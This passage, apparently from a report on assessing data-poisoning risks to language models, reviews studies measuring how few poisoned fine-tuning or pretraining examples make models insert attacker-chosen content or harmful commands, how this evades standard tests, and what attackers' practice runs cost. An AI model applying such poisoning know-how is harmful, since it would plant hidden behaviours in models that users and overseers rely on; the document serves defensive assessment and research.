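Testing a model too early can also give false reassurance, so an assessor should test the version that users will get. Straight after pretraining, the model produced the harmful command for only 30.2% of requests on average, because it had not yet learned the format of a conversation. The rate tripled after clean fine-tuning taught it that format.

Attackers face the same problem when they want to check whether their poisons work on a pretrained model, even though writing the poisons may cost almost nothing. Hu and colleagues pretrained each of their largest models for 4.5 days on 16 H200 processors, or about 1,700 GPU-hours. At the $3 an hour used earlier, a practice run would cost more than $5,000. The H200 is a newer model that probably costs more to rent, so the actual cost may be higher.

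### Whether any model family is immune

Fine-tuning costs much less, so researchers can compare many more models. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 public models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones, about 1% of the total. They used a language model to write the poisoned examples, at a cost they call negligible. The attack makes the model insert content chosen by the attacker, such as the name of a country, whenever it performs one kind of task. It has no separate trigger and does not affect other tasks.

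The average success rate was 38.8%, but under the attack design that worked best against them, 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70%. The poisoned content appeared in other tasks only 0.47% of the time on average, and scores on standard tests hardly changed, so ordinary testing would probably miss the attack. Sun and colleagues conclude that no model family or size is immune. The table groups their results by family, with ranges where they tested more than one model.

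| Family | Models tested | Mean success over 16 designs (%) | Success of the best design (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 2 | 35.8–38.4 | 70.8–72.9 |
| Llama | 2 | 41.6–43.8 | 81.5–86.3 |
| Qwen | 6 | 30.1–52.2 | 73.7–91.5 |
| Mistral | 1 | 25.9 | 57.1 |
| Yi | 1 | 32.7 | 77.5 |

A low mean doesn't contradict their conclusion, because one successful attack is enough to show that a family isn't immune, and the last column contains at least one for each family. Even Mistral's 57.1% is far from immunity. But the maximum is weak evidence of how vulnerable a family is in general, and two of the five families had only one model in the test.

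The mean covers 16 designs, many of which an informed attacker would never use. The maximum is the result an attacker would get by trying all 16 and keeping the best. Each fine-tuning run took about half an hour on one H100, so trying them all would take about 8 GPU-hours and cost about $24. For public models, an assessor should therefore give more weight to the maximum.

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's model can't pick the best design for it, but a single design may work well enough across models. The design that worked best across all 12 models succeeded 77.9% of the time on average. This is much higher than the success rate of the image attacks on unknown networks in the benchmark, and it supports the idea that directly written text carries over easily between models.

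However, the designs also differ in the content they insert, and the same approach succeeded only 12.7% of the time with one other kind of content. An attacker who wants a specific result can't switch to whatever content is easiest to plant, so the success rate of the best of the 16 designs may overstate the danger from that attacker.

The best of 16 results is also likely to be high partly by chance. Success rates typically varied by about 5 percentage points when Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with different data, and three of the eleven models that exceeded 70% did so by less than four points. The count of "11 of 12" could easily change in a repetition, but the results would still support the conclusion that every family is vulnerable.

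The result is less certain to hold outside the main experiment. All the figures above come from one creative writing task. On two other tasks, the mean success rates were 22.0% and 12.3%. The victims also used LoRA, a popular kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. When Sun and colleagues trained all the weights of three models, the mean success rate fell from 43.1% to 4.7%. They suggest that full fine-tuning spreads the influence of the poisons over too many weights. But their learning rate for full fine-tuning was also ten times lower, and Souly and colleagues' results suggest that this alone could make ten poisons too few. Whatever the cause, the training method made more difference than the choice of family.

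Sun and colleagues' results can't show whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data matters, because the main experiment varied neither. A smaller test doubled the number from 10 to 20, but this doubled the share too. The victim models also went through the data six times, so with 10 poisons each model saw 60 poisoned examples, counting repeats. That is about as many as the 50 to 90 that GPT-3.5-turbo needed in a single pass. The match may be a coincidence, since the behaviours and models differ, but it is still a reason to check how many times each model went through its data before comparing counts.

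Findings differ on whether larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning. Sun and colleagues found no clear link between size and vulnerability. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the success rate with the more effective trigger rose from 13.1% for the smallest model to 92.7% for the largest, on the same amount of data. Size may matter differently in fine-tuning and pretraining. None of the three main studies found larger models harder to poison, so an assessor has no basis for treating size as protection, but the models tested were much smaller than the largest in use.

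### Which assessment steps carry over

The compute needed to craft poisons is still worth checking, but it no longer distinguishes practical attacks from impractical ones. An assessor should instead ask how many poisons the attack needs, how long they are and how often the victim trains on them. The compute needed for a practice run also matters, because it determines whether the attacker can test designs and choose the best one or has to guess.

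The second step, checking how far success carries over, needs different tests. For directly written text, the results above vary more with the planted behaviour, the task and the training method than with the model family. Tests of whether an attack on language models is general-purpose should therefore cover several behaviours and, if the claim concerns fine-tuning, both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

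Testing an attack under ordinary training is still essential, but for language models this means every training stage up to release. Image transformations such as cropping, colour rounding and compression have no direct equivalent for text. Without a perturbation bound, stealth depends on whether a filter or a reader would find the poisoned text suspicious.

The earlier warning about small numbers of trials also applies here. Hu and colleagues tested each model on about 1,000 requests, but they trained only three models on the main budget for each combination of size and trigger. For the middle size with the more effective trigger, success ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across the three models.

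Access to the training data gains the most importance of any step, and an assessor should judge it differently when the number of poisons needed is fixed. If a larger dataset draws on more open sources, the attacker has more places to put roughly the same number of poisons.
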